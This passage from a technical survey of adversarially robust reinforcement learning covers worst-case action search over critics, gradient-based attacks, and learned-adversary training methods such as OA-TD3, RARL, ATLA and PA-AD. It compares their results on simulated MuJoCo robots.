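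This method can be too slow because the network can have too many pieces. Froese and colleagues show that it takes time proportional to n^((ℓ−1)d) times a polynomial in the size of the problem, where n is the width of the network, ℓ − 1 is the number of hidden layers, and d is the number of action dimensions. For a critic with two hidden layers of 256 units, the first factor is 256⁶, or about 3 × 10¹⁴, on Hopper and about 10⁸² on Humanoid. These are upper limits, and a trained critic may have far fewer pieces.

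No known method avoids such growth in every case. In the 2017 paper that introduced the Reluplex solver, Katz and colleagues proved that checking whether a ReLU network satisfies given limits on its inputs and outputs is NP-complete. Nobody has found a fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and finding one would give fast algorithms for thousands of others, including many scheduling and logic problems. The same team explained in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) that fixing every unit as on or off leaves an easy linear problem, but that n units have up to 2ⁿ settings. Their test networks, from an aircraft collision-avoidance system, had 300 units each. Reluplex handled them by delaying the choice for each unit until the solution required it.

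The inner minimum is taken over a box of allowed inputs. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) shows how to turn any formula of 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, into a ReLU network on the unit box. The network's maximum is a known whole number n if some assignment makes the formula true, and at most n − 1 otherwise. Finding the maximum therefore solves the logic problem, and so does finding the minimum of the same network with the sign of its output reversed.

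A construction by Froese and colleagues illustrates how a network's extreme value can be hard to find. The network encodes the question of whether a graph with nodes in three colours contains three mutually connected nodes, one of each colour. It has one input per colour. Its output rises by up to 1 in a narrow spike wherever an input equals the number that stands for a node, and by up to 1 along a narrow ridge wherever the sum of two inputs matches an edge between two nodes. The three inputs and the three pairs of inputs can each add at most 1, so the output reaches 6 only if the three nodes exist, and otherwise never exceeds 5. Three colours are easy to check by brute force, but the problem becomes hard as the number of colours grows, and each colour adds one input dimension.

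This network has only one hidden layer, so making the critic shallow does not avoid the problem. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) had already proved that deciding whether such a network ever gives a positive output is NP-complete. Froese and colleagues prove that approximating the maximum within any constant factor is also NP-hard. A low input dimension does not help if the network can be arbitrarily deep, since *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves NP-completeness for networks with four inputs between 0 and 1 and only four units per layer. If the critic has few layers and few torques, as Hopper's does, the running time grows only polynomially with the width, although the exponent is 6 for two hidden layers.

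NP-hardness concerns the worst possible network, and a trained critic may be much easier to search. *CAQL* (Ryu, Chow and colleagues, 2019) tested this on simulated robots. Its agent needed the highest-valued action rather than the lowest, but the computation is the same apart from the sign. The paper expressed the critic as a mixed-integer program, with one on/off variable per ReLU unit, and used a standard solver, which can rule out large groups of on/off settings at once. When the solver finishes, its answer is provably the best.

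Exact search worked only for small critics. Ryu and colleagues used two hidden layers of 32 and 16 units and cut episodes from 1,000 steps to 200, since longer tasks usually need larger networks. For full-length episodes, with critics of up to 400 and 300 units, they used gradient ascent instead. On Ant, with torques limited to between −0.1 and 0.1, an exact search took a median of about 81 milliseconds. At that speed, the 256 million searches assumed earlier would take nearly eight months if run one after another.

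Exact solutions did not always improve the agent. On Hopper with the full torque range, the exact solver averaged a return of 460, compared with 428 for gradient ascent, a small difference given standard deviations of about 150. On Humanoid with torques between −0.25 and 0.25, gradient ascent did better, averaging 623 compared with 460 for the exact solver. Ryu and colleagues suspect that the small critic was too inaccurate for the harder task, so the action that maximized it was often one whose value it overestimated. A robust agent runs a similar risk when it searches for the worst action, because the action that minimizes an inaccurate critic may be harmless.

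### How far a small attack budget helps

Most attacks limit the adversary to part of the torque range. In the one-joint example, an action attack with ε = 0.1 can only move the torque from 0.2 to a value between 0.1 and 0.3. Five grid points across this interval are 0.05 apart, and the steepest slope there is about 0.29, so the error bound falls from 0.55 to about 0.007. The worst action is now a = 0.3, with a value of about −0.022. The grid includes this action exactly because it is an endpoint of the interval.

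For a given guaranteed error, halving the budget halves the number of levels each joint needs. This makes the list of actions about 8 times shorter for Hopper, which has 3 joints, and 131,000 times shorter for Humanoid, which has 17. However, the list still grows exponentially with the number of joints. *Breaking the Grid* (Hoppe, Akkerman and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in logistics and other tasks with up to 10³⁶ discrete actions. If each of N components can move up to L steps in either direction from a proposed action, there are (2L + 1)^N candidates nearby. For Humanoid, letting each torque stay the same or move one step of 0.08 up or down gives 3¹⁷, or 129 million, actions. Training would take about a year at a billion evaluations per second. Even keeping only the two ends of each torque's range leaves 2¹⁷ combinations to check.

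The problem is also NP-hard for small budgets. Multiplying the first layer's weights by 1,000 and adjusting its offsets turns a network that is hard to search on the unit box into one that is just as hard to search on a box a thousandth as wide. The resulting critic is extremely steep, though, and training may never produce one like it. On an ordinary critic, a smaller box crosses fewer creases. If it crosses none, the critic is linear inside the box, and the sign of the slope for each torque gives the worst action, as it did for CARRL's linear bound.

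The timings in *CAQL* only partly support its claim that smaller torque ranges often make the program easier to solve. Narrowing the range from ±0.25 to ±0.1 reduced the median time on Ant only from 88 to 81 milliseconds, and on Humanoid it raised the median from 71 to 146. When the solver was allowed to stop at rougher answers early in training, the narrower range was faster on both robots, taking 40 milliseconds instead of 62 on Ant and 29 instead of 40 on Humanoid. Each setting used a separately trained critic, so these differences do not come from the range alone.

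In an observation attack, even a small ε may allow a wide range of torques, because a deep policy network can greatly amplify a change in its input. Searching over false observations instead of torques guarantees that the attack can produce every candidate, but there are more numbers to vary. With three values for each number, Hopper's 11 observed numbers give 177,147 candidates, compared with 27 for its three torques, and Humanoid's 348 observed numbers give about 10¹⁶⁶.

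## Following the critic's gradient to a bad action

A gradient search follows a single path through the reachable set instead of covering the whole set with a grid. Backpropagation, the calculation used to train a network's weights, also gives the slope of the critic's output with respect to each torque. Repeatedly moving the torques down this slope leads to an action with a lower value.

### Projected gradient descent

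Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, popularised projected gradient descent as a way to find small changes to an image that make a classifier fail. They climbed the classifier's error. A search for the worst-case action descends the critic instead:

a ← clip( a − η · sign(∇Q(s, a)) )

Here ∇Q lists the slope of Q with respect to each torque. The sign function keeps only the signs of these slopes, so every torque moves by the step size η. Clipping is the projection step, which returns any torque outside the allowed box to the nearest edge.

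The three-joint robot from earlier has torques (0.5, −0.2, 0.95), with ε = 0.1. Suppose the critic's slopes are (2, −0.3, −5) and η = 0.04. One step gives (0.46, −0.16, 0.99). A second step would give (0.42, −0.12, 1.03), but the motor limit cuts the last torque to 1. If the slopes keep their signs, a third step ends at (0.4, −0.1, 1), a corner of the box. If the critic is linear inside the box, this corner is the worst action.

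Each step takes one forward and one backward pass through the critic, so 20 steps take 40 passes, whether the robot has 3 joints or 17. The 256 million searches assumed earlier would need about 10¹⁰ passes, which would take about ten seconds at a billion per second, compared with 1.7 years for Ant's coarse grid. Real training is much slower because each step has to wait for the previous one. Restarting from several random points multiplies the number of passes by the number of starts.

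### Stopping in the wrong valley

On the one-joint critic Q(a) = a⁴ − a² + 0.2a, the slope at the agent's torque of 0.2 is −0.168, so descent raises the torque. It stops near 0.65, at a local minimum with a value of −0.114. The true minimum is −0.396, at a = −0.753, on the other side of a peak at a = 0.102. With small steps, every start to the right of the peak ends at 0.65 and every start to the left ends at −0.753. A random start between −1 and 1 leads to the true minimum 55% of the time, and the best of four random starts leads there 96% of the time. Nobody knows these odds for a real critic with eight or seventeen torques.

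A small attack budget makes the search more reliable. For any ε up to 0.45, descent from 0.2 finds the worst allowed action, because the adversary can't yet reach the deeper valley.

When gradient search fails, it always overestimates the minimum, and so understates the threat. This is because the adversary can cause any action the search returns, so that action's value cannot be below the true minimum. The interval bounds in WocaR-DQN err in the other direction, by underestimating the minimum. The Bellman operator compounds the error from gradient search as it does the error from a grid, so at γ = 0.99 the gap of 0.282 on the one-joint critic could leave the critic's values as much as 28 too high.

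Mądry and colleagues tested restarts by running the search from 100,000 random points for each of five test images. The searches ended far apart, but the classifier's error at those end points was nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. They acknowledged that isolated, much worse points could still exist. Their result also may not carry over to critics, since the one-joint critic has two valleys of very different depths. Ryu and colleagues studied a problem closer to this one and found that gradient search did nearly as well as an exact solver on Hopper.

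### Which slope to follow

*Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee, Ghadai and colleagues, 2019) used this kind of search to attack trained agents by altering their actions. The attack ran gradient descent on the agent's Q-function if it had one. For agents without one, such as PPO, it descended the policy's probability density instead, assuming that likely actions are good ones.

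A Gaussian policy's density is a poor guide to harm because descending it only pushes each torque further from the mean, on whichever side the random draw landed. The attack can still do damage if the budget is large. In *Robustifying Reinforcement Learning Agents via Action Space Adversarial Training*, Tan, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020) applied it to PPO agents landing a simulated spacecraft with two controls, each ranging from −1 to 1, and allowed a total change of 1 per step. The attack cut an ordinary agent's average reward from 2.21 to 0.74, on a scale where a clean landing earns 2.5 to 3. Agents trained under the attack scored 2.39 against it and 2.21 without it. Training under a different limit, which spread the change more evenly over the two controls, lowered the robust agents' score without an attack to 1.74.

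A one-step search with an ordinary critic also ignores later attacks. Lee and colleagues' look-ahead attack accounts for them by running a copy of the environment several steps forward, computing a push for each step, and dividing a shared budget among the pushes. It did significantly more damage than the one-step attack with the same total budget. An adversary-aware critic can similarly account for later attacks without the simulation.

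### One step in M3DDPG

Training repeats the search so often that Li, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, cut it to a single step. Their algorithm, M3DDPG, trains several agents in a shared world. Each agent has a critic that takes every agent's action as input, and the other agents' actions play the part of the adversary's. When agent i learns, its own action stays fixed, while the action of every other agent j moves in the direction that hurts agent i:

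aⱼ ← aⱼ − α ∇Q / ‖∇Q‖

The gradient here is taken with respect to aⱼ, and dividing it by its length makes every shift the same size. The shifted actions enter both the critic's target and the policy update. The method sets no separate bound on the shift, so α is both the step size and the attack budget. At α = 0, the method reduces to MADDPG, the multi-agent algorithm it extends. On the one-joint critic, α = 0.1 moves the torque from 0.2 to 0.3 and lowers the value from 0.002 to −0.022.

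Li and colleagues tested M3DDPG on four multi-agent games in a two-dimensional particle world, none involving a robot with joints. In one game, predators chase prey, and in another, two agents try to keep a rival from learning which landmark is their target. In all four games, M3DDPG agents did best against MADDPG opponents, and MADDPG agents did worst against M3DDPG opponents. In a harder test, they froze the trained agents and trained a new opponent purely to lower their reward. The M3DDPG agents kept more of their reward than the MADDPG agents in every game.

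Li and colleagues concede that a single step explores only the locally worst situation, so an agent may still fail against a very different opponent. Sun, Kim and How (2021), in *ROMAX*, add that training on the result maximises an upper bound on the worst case, which can rise without the worst case improving. They also found the method highly sensitive to α. In their runs, M3DDPG beat MADDPG overall in the predator game (−1.53 against −2.19, summed over both roles) but lost narrowly in the hiding game (−1.55 against −1.46). When they trained new predators against a frozen prey, the two algorithms did about equally well.

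Later papers that use M3DDPG as a baseline often choose very small steps. Li and colleagues tried values of α from 0.001 to 0.1. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023) tuned the step between 0.00001 and 0.01, and *SAJA* (2025) set it to 0.001. With steps this small, the baseline has almost no adversary, so beating it is weak evidence against gradient search in general.

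### Optimal Adversary-aware Policy Iteration

Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, build a full training method around the multi-step search. The setting is an action attack on a single agent, in which the adversary adds a push δ of at most ε to each torque. Their framework, Optimal Adversary-aware Policy Iteration (OA-PI), alternates between two steps. The evaluation step learns an adversary-aware critic with the operator

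new Q(s, a) = r + γ E[ min over δ of E[ Q(s′, a′ + δ) ] ], with a′ drawn from π(s′)

where the outer average covers next states and the inner one covers the policy's random choice of action. This is the worst-attack operator from WocaR-RL with the box of pushed torques as its reachable set. The improvement step then changes the policy to maximise the same minimum. Suppose one torque is worth 10, but a push within the budget can cut that to 2, while another is worth 8 and cannot fall below 7. The new policy picks the torque worth 8.

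Nie and colleagues prove that the operator is a contraction, by the argument used for WocaR-RL, and that its values converge to the policy's value under the strongest adversary. They also prove that an improvement step never lowers this worst-case value in any state, and that alternating policy evaluation with this step leads to the optimal robust policy.

The printed proof of that last result swaps the order of the maximum and the minimum, which can change the value. For example, let Q(a) = −|a| and let an adversary shift the action by up to ε = 0.1. An agent that must choose without knowing the shift aims at 0 and gets −0.1 in the worst case. If the agent knows the shift in advance, it can cancel the shift and get 0. The result still holds for deterministic policies, because the usual policy-iteration argument works with the correct order.

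### From the theory to OA-TD3 and OA-PPO

OA-TD3 applies the idea to TD3, a refinement of DDPG that trains two ordinary critics and uses the lower estimate. It adds one adversary-aware critic, Q_adv, and trains the policy μ to maximise

ω Q(s, μ(s)) + (1 − ω) Q_adv(s, μ(s) + δ*)

where δ* is the worst push that the search finds. The weight ω, between 0.4 and 0.6 depending on the task, trades reward without an attack against reward under one.

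The two terms can pull the policy's weights in opposite directions. When their gradients have a negative dot product, OA-TD3 applies gradient surgery, a technique from multi-task learning that removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other. For example, if the gradients are (2, 0) for ordinary reward and (−1, 1) for robustness, their plain average, (0.5, 0.5), does not improve robustness, because its dot product with (−1, 1) is zero. Surgery changes the gradients to (1, 1) and (0, 1), and their average, (0.5, 1), improves both terms.

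OA-PPO adds the same kind of critic to PPO. It blends the critic's worst-case value with PPO's usual estimate of how good an action was. This produces a single gradient, so OA-PPO doesn't need gradient surgery.

Both algorithms find δ* with 15 to 20 steps of projected gradient descent and a step size of ε divided by the number of steps. A search that starts from the agent's own action can therefore reach the edge of the box only on its last step, and only if the slope never changes sign. The formula in the paper's appendix has a plus sign before the gradient, which would find the best action, but the surrounding text shows that it should be a minus. The gradient search in WocaR-RL's continuous version takes 50 steps.

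### What the theorems no longer cover

The contraction proof requires both critics to be minimised over the same set, but gradient descent covers only the points along its path, which depends on the critic. On the one-joint critic, a search from a = 0.102 starts just left of the hilltop and ends in the deep valley, where the critic's value is −0.396. Subtracting 0.001a from the critic changes no value by more than 0.001, but it moves the hilltop slightly to the left, so the same search ends in the shallow valley at a value of about −0.115, a difference of 0.28. An update that uses this search can therefore magnify differences between critics, and the proof no longer shows that the values converge. If they do converge, their limits are at or above the true worst-case values.

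The improvement theorem also no longer applies when the search misses the true minimum, because it compares exact minima before and after the policy changes. A new policy can raise the minimum that the search finds while a missed action gets worse. An inexact search also undermines the policy's gradient. OA-TD3 holds δ* fixed while it adjusts the policy, which Tan and colleagues justify by Danskin's theorem, but that theorem requires δ* to be the true worst push.

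The policy also departs from the theorem by maximising a blend of two objectives instead of the worst case alone. In OA-PPO, the search for δ* begins after the policy has drawn its random action, whereas the operator's adversary must choose before the draw. This gives OA-PPO's adversary more information than the theory allows, which makes the values too pessimistic and may offset some of the search's optimism.

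### Results on simulated robots

Nie and colleagues trained every method with at least ten random seeds, for two million steps on most tasks with PPO and one million with TD3. The budget ε was 0.15 on Ant and 0.2 on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, with torques scaled to between −1 and 1. They list Humanoid as a task but omit it from the tables of results under attack, so those results only cover robots with up to eight joints.

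Each agent faced four attacks. The random attack draws a push uniformly from the box, and the corner attack pushes every torque by the full ε in a random direction. Min-Q runs gradient descent on an ordinary critic, and Min-OA-Q runs 30 steps of gradient descent on an adversary-aware critic. Both of these attacks use a new critic trained for each agent. Among the agents, PPO-Noise trains under random pushes, and PPO-Min-Q is OA-PPO with an ordinary critic in place of the adversary-aware one.

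| Task | Training | No attack | Random | Corner | Min-Q | Min-OA-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | PPO | 2,964 | 2,429 | 1,876 | 540 | −114 |
| | PPO-Noise | 2,760 | 2,387 | 1,753 | 764 | 58 |
| | PPO-Min-Q | 2,803 | 2,381 | 1,620 | 578 | −40 |
| | OA-PPO | 3,135 | 2,588 | 1,961 | 890 | 523 |
| Walker2d | PPO | 4,324 | 4,283 | 3,992 | 2,511 | 1,319 |
| | PPO-Noise | 4,366 | 4,393 | 4,179 | 2,621 | 899 |
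| | PPO-Min-Q | 3,993 | 3,822 | 3,596 | 2,501 | 1,415 |
| | OA-PPO | 4,705 | 4,650 | 4,538 | 3,291 | 1,936 |
| Hopper | PPO | 3,180 | 2,916 | 2,713 | 1,551 | 1,473 |
| | PPO-Noise | 3,108 | 2,951 | 2,668 | 2,092 | 1,773 |
| | PPO-Min-Q | 3,240 | 3,044 | 2,921 | 2,397 | 1,852 |
| | OA-PPO | 3,413 | 3,379 | 3,244 | 2,967 | 2,575 |

OA-PPO has the highest average in every column. On Walker2d it averages 1,936 under the strongest attack, compared with 1,415 for the best alternative. Nie and colleagues highlight this as a 37% gain, but the standard errors are 381 and 356, so the difference is only about one standard error. The evidence is firmer on Hopper, where OA-PPO leads by 723 points, more than three standard errors. Since PPO-Min-Q differs from OA-PPO only in its critic, the Hopper result is also the best evidence that the adversary-aware critic helps.

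The TD3 experiments include NR/PR-MDP, the approach of Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, which trains a second network as the adversary. It has two variants, and the table gives the better of their two scores for each task and attack.

| Task | Training | No attack | Random | Corner | Min-Q | Min-OA-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | TD3 | 5,548 | 5,447 | 4,656 | 3,435 | 719 |
| | TD3-Noise | 5,330 | 4,766 | 4,360 | 3,283 | 2,130 |
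| | NR/PR-MDP | 705 | 439 | 411 | 184 | 56 |
| | OA-TD3 | 6,228 | 5,793 | 5,201 | 4,928 | 2,853 |
| | OA-TD3, no surgery | 5,587 | 5,258 | 4,925 | 4,565 | 2,127 |
| Walker2d | TD3 | 3,953 | 3,925 | 3,581 | 1,938 | 740 |
| | TD3-Noise | 3,830 | 3,790 | 3,819 | 3,189 | 1,064 |
| | NR/PR-MDP | 2,616 | 2,571 | 2,467 | 2,389 | 1,070 |
| | OA-TD3 | 4,725 | 4,713 | 4,637 | 4,006 | 1,172 |
| | OA-TD3, no surgery | 4,227 | 4,224 | 4,184 | 3,940 | 1,068 |
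| Hopper | TD3 | 3,155 | 2,145 | 2,134 | 1,110 | 621 |
| | TD3-Noise | 2,887 | 2,814 | 2,519 | 1,149 | 778 |
| | NR/PR-MDP | 2,865 | 2,830 | 2,791 | 2,381 | 806 |
| | OA-TD3 | 3,618 | 3,433 | 3,174 | 2,554 | 914 |
| | OA-TD3, no surgery | 3,073 | 3,050 | 2,467 | 1,025 | 812 |
| HalfCheetah | TD3 | 9,745 | 8,985 | 7,661 | 5,984 | 2,941 |
| | TD3-Noise | 11,167 | 10,485 | 8,802 | 6,379 | 2,902 |
| | NR/PR-MDP | 1,461 | 1,390 | 1,357 | 1,323 | 676 |
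| | OA-TD3 | 12,088 | 11,036 | 9,519 | 7,786 | 3,228 |
| | OA-TD3, no surgery | 10,458 | 9,575 | 8,181 | 6,436 | 2,954 |

Ant is the best case for OA-TD3, which scores 6,228 there without an attack and 2,853 under the strongest one, compared with 5,548 and 719 for TD3. However, training with random noise closes two thirds of the gap under the strongest attack, and OA-TD3 without gradient surgery does no better than noise under that attack. On the other three robots, OA-TD3 leads the next-best method under Min-OA-Q by about 100 to 270 points, well within the standard errors. Its advantage is clearer under weaker attacks, such as Min-Q on Ant and HalfCheetah.

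Robust training raised these agents' scores even when there was no attacker. Nie and colleagues built a small maze that shows how robust training changes behaviour. TD3 shortened its route by steering a ball close to the walls, where a push could cause a collision, while OA-TD3 kept the ball farther away from them.

NR/PR-MDP did very badly on Ant and HalfCheetah even without an attack. This may be partly because Nie and colleagues tuned ε and ω separately for each task but ran NR/PR-MDP with the settings recommended in its original paper.

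The protection also depends heavily on the size of the attack. On Walker2d, an OA-TD3 agent trained with a budget of ε = 0.2 scored 4,099 under Min-OA-Q at a budget of 0.1, 1,172 at 0.2 and 351 at 0.4. TD3 scored 2,492, 740 and 95 at the same budgets.

The search makes up most of the extra training time. OA-TD3 took 5.4 hours on Walker2d and TD3 took 1.9, while OA-PPO took 3.1 and PPO 1.6. Because the robust agents learned faster per step, OA-PPO needed 1.5 hours to match PPO's final score without an attack, and OA-TD3 needed 2.7 hours to match TD3's.

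All the scores under Min-OA-Q share a weakness, because the attack uses the same kind of critic and search as the defence, with 30 steps instead of 15 to 20. It is a serious attack, since it lowered the return more than Min-Q did for every agent in both tables. But if gradient descent tends to miss certain harmful actions during training, it will probably miss them in the test too. PA-AD revealed weaknesses in SA-PPO that an earlier learned adversary had missed, but Nie and colleagues did not test their agents against any learned adversary.

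## Training a second network as the adversary

Gradient search starts from scratch for every transition and discards the result. A second policy network can store what such searches find in its weights. It takes a state as input and outputs a harmful action, and training adjusts the weights to lower the agent's return. Finding a harmful action then takes one forward pass, compared with about 40 passes for a 20-step search.

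Training an adversary network adds a second learning problem. The network has to find bad actions for every state at once, against an agent that keeps changing. Like gradient search, it can err only by overestimating the minimum, so a poor adversary makes the critic too optimistic.

### Pushing the robot's body

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (RARL), trained an adversary to apply forces to the robot. It can push Hopper's foot, both of Walker2d's feet, or HalfCheetah's torso and feet. The adversary leaves the agent's input and torques alone, so this is neither an observation attack nor an action attack. The rationale is that simulator errors act like extra forces. For example, a floor with more friction than the simulated one resembles a force that opposes the foot's motion. An agent that withstands the pushes should therefore also cope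 with unexpected friction or mass.

Solving this two-player game exactly would take time exponential in the number of actions. RARL instead alternates between training the agent against a frozen adversary and training the adversary against a frozen agent. Both use TRPO, a forerunner of PPO that learns from the returns of whole episodes, so the adversary can be trained without the slope of a critic. Its random exploration can also help it escape a shallow local minimum.

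The learned pushes make physical sense. The adversary pushes against Hopper's motion while the robot is in the air, and lifts the robot to reduce friction when its foot is on the ground. When the task is to balance a pole on a moving cart, the adversary pushes in the direction the cart is already travelling, because pushing the other way would help the agent brake.

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task. With no adversary, the best RARL policy scored 5,854 on Walker2d and 5,444 on HalfCheetah, compared with 5,418 and 5,093 for ordinary TRPO. On Hopper the two were about equal. RARL agents also did better when a new adversary attacked the frozen agents, and when mass or friction changed. But RARL was compared only with agents trained without any disturbance, so random pushes might have helped as well.

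### Taking over or blending in

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, studied two forms of action attack. The probabilistic form, PR-MDP, is the model described earlier in which the adversary sometimes takes over, here with probability α. This resembles an occasional hard shove. In the noisy form, NR-MDP, the environment always carries out a blend of the agent's action a and the adversary's action b:

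executed action = (1 − α)a + αb

This resembles a constant force, such as extra weight. At α = 0.1, an agent that chooses a torque of 0.5 gets between 0.35 and 0.55, and one that chooses the maximum of 1 gets between 0.8 and 1.

The noisy form is harder to solve. PR-MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, but in NR-MDP the agent may need to act at random. Suppose the reward is the square of the executed torque. At α = 0.1, an agent that always chooses 1 gets 0.8² = 0.64, because the adversary chooses −1. If the agent tosses a coin between 1 and −1, the adversary cannot know which direction to oppose, so its best choice is 0 and the agent gets 0.9² = 0.81.

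For PR-MDP, Tessler and colleagues prove that a form of alternating training converges when the number of states is finite. Each round finds the agent's best reply to the current adversary, then moves the adversary a fraction η of the way towards the worst action in each state. The distance to the optimal value is multiplied by 1 − η + γη each round. At γ = 0.99, the distance shrinks by 1% per round for η = 1 and by 0.1% for η = 0.1.

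AR-DDPG (action-robust DDPG) is the neural network version. It has one critic, an agent network μ and an adversary network ν. The critic's target for PR-MDP is

r + γ[ (1 − α) Q(s′, μ(s′)) + α Q(s′, ν(s′)) ]

and for NR-MDP it is

r + γ Q(s′, (1 − α)μ(s′) + αν(s′)).

In both formulas, the output of ν stands in for the inner minimum. Suppose that α = 0.1, the agent's action is worth 10 and the worst action is worth 2. The bracket in the first formula should equal 9.2, but if ν outputs an action worth 8, it equals 9.8. Both networks train on the same stored transitions, with the agent's output moving up the critic's gradient and the adversary's moving down it. This needs no extra simulation, but as with other gradient searches, ν can get stuck in a local minimum and miss the worst action.

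Tessler and colleagues tuned the method on Hopper and chose α = 0.1. They made ten agent updates per adversary update for PR-MDP and one for NR-MDP. Both versions beat DDPG on most MuJoCo tasks, even with no disturbance, whereas Nie and colleagues got very low scores for the same approach on Ant and HalfCheetah. Tessler and colleagues' tests replaced some actions with random ones and changed the robots' masses, but did not include a learned attacker, so they provide little evidence about worst-case performance.

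Part of the benefit came from exploration. PR-MDP agents outperformed DDPG even without the random noise that DDPG normally adds to its actions. When the adversary did not interfere with data collection, PR-MDP lost its advantage, while NR-MDP kept most of its advantage.

### Learning to falsify observations

Zhang and colleagues turned their SA-RL attack into a training method called ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries). The adversary outputs a shift for each number in the agent's observation, and the algorithm clips the shifts to the budget. The agent and adversary take turns making one PPO update, each using the same amount of new experience, so half of the simulation is used only to train the adversary.

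Memory helps an agent that receives false observations, so Zhang and colleagues also trained agents with an LSTM, a network that carries information from one step to the next. A third version added SA-PPO's penalty for changing actions in response to false observations. For each setting they trained 21 agents and reported the one with median robustness. Each cell below gives the return without an attack, then the lowest return under six kinds of attack.

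| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 7,117 / −660 | 5,687 / −872 |
| Critic-gradient attacks | 2,755 / 291 | 4,058 / 733 | 5,241 / 447 | 3,469 / −672 |
| SA-PPO | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 4,292 / 2,511 |
| ATLA | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 5,417 / 2,170 | 4,894 / 33 |
| ATLA, LSTM | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,766 / 2,485 | 5,612 / 716 |
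| ATLA, LSTM and penalty | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 6,157 / 4,806 | 5,359 / 3,765 |

The second row comes closest to a direct comparison between gradient search and a learned adversary. Its agents trained against observations perturbed using the gradient of an ordinary critic, and on every task they did worse under attack than plain ATLA agents. The comparison is not entirely fair to gradient search, because an ordinary critic doesn't account for future attacks.

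Memory helped only when combined with an adversary. On Ant, a PPO agent with an LSTM but no adversary in training still fell to −513 under attack. Plain ATLA also did poorly, scoring 33. Most of the final protection on Ant seems to come from the penalty, which gives 2,511 without a learned adversary in training.

### Choosing the action before the observation

Ant is also the robot with the most numbers to falsify. In the version that Zhang and colleagues used, ATLA's adversary had to choose 111 shifts at every step, although the environment responds only to the agent's 8 torques. PA-AD, the attack by Sun and colleagues, exploits this difference by splitting the adversary in two. A network called the director chooses a target action â. A gradient search, which they call the actor, then looks for the allowed observation that brings the agent's output closest to it:

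minimise ‖π(ŝ) − â‖ over all ŝ in the box

The policy from earlier reads two observations x and y, both truly 0, and outputs the torques 2x + y and x − y. The director may output a request for (0.3, 0.2), which no false observation within a budget of 0.1 can produce. The nearest reachable pair is (0.2, 0.1), at x = 0.1 and y = 0. The director learns from the agent's lost reward which requests do the most damage.

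The split does not weaken the adversary if the search for the observation succeeds, because any false observation leads the agent to some action, and the director can select exactly that action as its target. The split also reduces the number of outputs that reinforcement learning has to get right by trial and error, from 11 to 3 on Hopper and from 111 to 8 on Ant, and would reduce it from 348 to 17 on Humanoid.

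The gap is widest for images, where SA-RL must choose a shift for thousands of pixels and PA-AD picks only one of up to 18 commands. Sun and colleagues trained both attacks for the same number of steps against DQN agents, with tiny budgets. In Pong, SA-RL left the agent with 20 of its 21 points, while PA-AD made it lose every point. In RoadRunner, the agent kept 43,615 of 46,278 points under SA-RL and none under PA-AD. On HalfCheetah, where the agent observes only 17 numbers, SA-RL was slightly stronger.

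If the agent draws at random from a finite list of actions, the director chooses a direction for changing the action probabilities, and the search pushes as far that way as the budget allows. Sun and colleagues prove that at least one strongest adversary always pushes to the limit. Intuitively, the expected value is a weighted average of the action values, so it changes at a constant rate along any one direction. This reasoning fails with continuous torques, since the worst torque on the one-joint critic, −0.753, lies between the ends of the range. A target action avoids the problem because it specifies how far to push as well as the direction.

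PA-AD loses some of the speed of a learned adversary because it runs a gradient search at every step. This search is easier than minimising a critic, since it only has to match a known target. It also requires access to the agent's weights, which are available during training.

PA-ATLA is alternating training with PA-AD as the adversary. Sun and colleagues compared it with the strongest ATLA agents, those with an LSTM and a penalty:

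| Task | Training | No attack | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | ATLA | 3,291 | 1,772 | 1,232 |
| | PA-ATLA | 3,449 | 1,529 | 2,521 |
| Walker2d | ATLA | 3,842 | 3,663 | 1,224 |
| | PA-ATLA | 4,178 | 3,450 | 2,248 |
| HalfCheetah | ATLA | 6,157 | 5,058 | 2,576 |
| | PA-ATLA | 6,289 | 4,872 | 3,840 |
| Ant | ATLA | 5,359 | 3,765 | 220 |
| | PA-ATLA | 5,469 | 3,694 | 2,986 |

PA-ATLA roughly doubles the return under PA-AD on Hopper and Walker2d and raises it from 220 to 2,986 on Ant. It lowers the return only slightly under SA-RL and not at all without an attack, and it needs fewer training steps than ATLA.

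### An adversary that is too weak

ATLA's result on Ant also shows how an undertrained adversary can make an agent look more robust than it is. The agent kept 70% of its normal return against SA-RL, the kind of adversary it had trained with, but only 4% against PA-AD with the same budget. The reverse happened on Hopper, where PA-ATLA's agent trained against PA-AD and lost far more return to SA-RL than to PA-AD.

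One response is to train against several adversaries. RAP, an early method, averages the agent's score over a population of adversaries, which can hide a serious weakness. If an agent scores 3,000 against each of nine adversaries and 0 against the tenth, its average is 2,700. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) proposes ROLAH, which keeps a group of adversaries but updates only the k that currently lower the agent's score the most. With k = 2, the average over those adversaries in the example is 1,500.

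In the test, ten new adversaries trained against each frozen agent, and ROLAH agents withstood them better than RAP agents did. RARL's single adversary protected agents reasonably well against simple action noise but less well against learned attacks. How the group learns seems to matter more than its size. A variant that updated every adversary performed badly even against the worst member of its own group.

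### Two learners that chase each other

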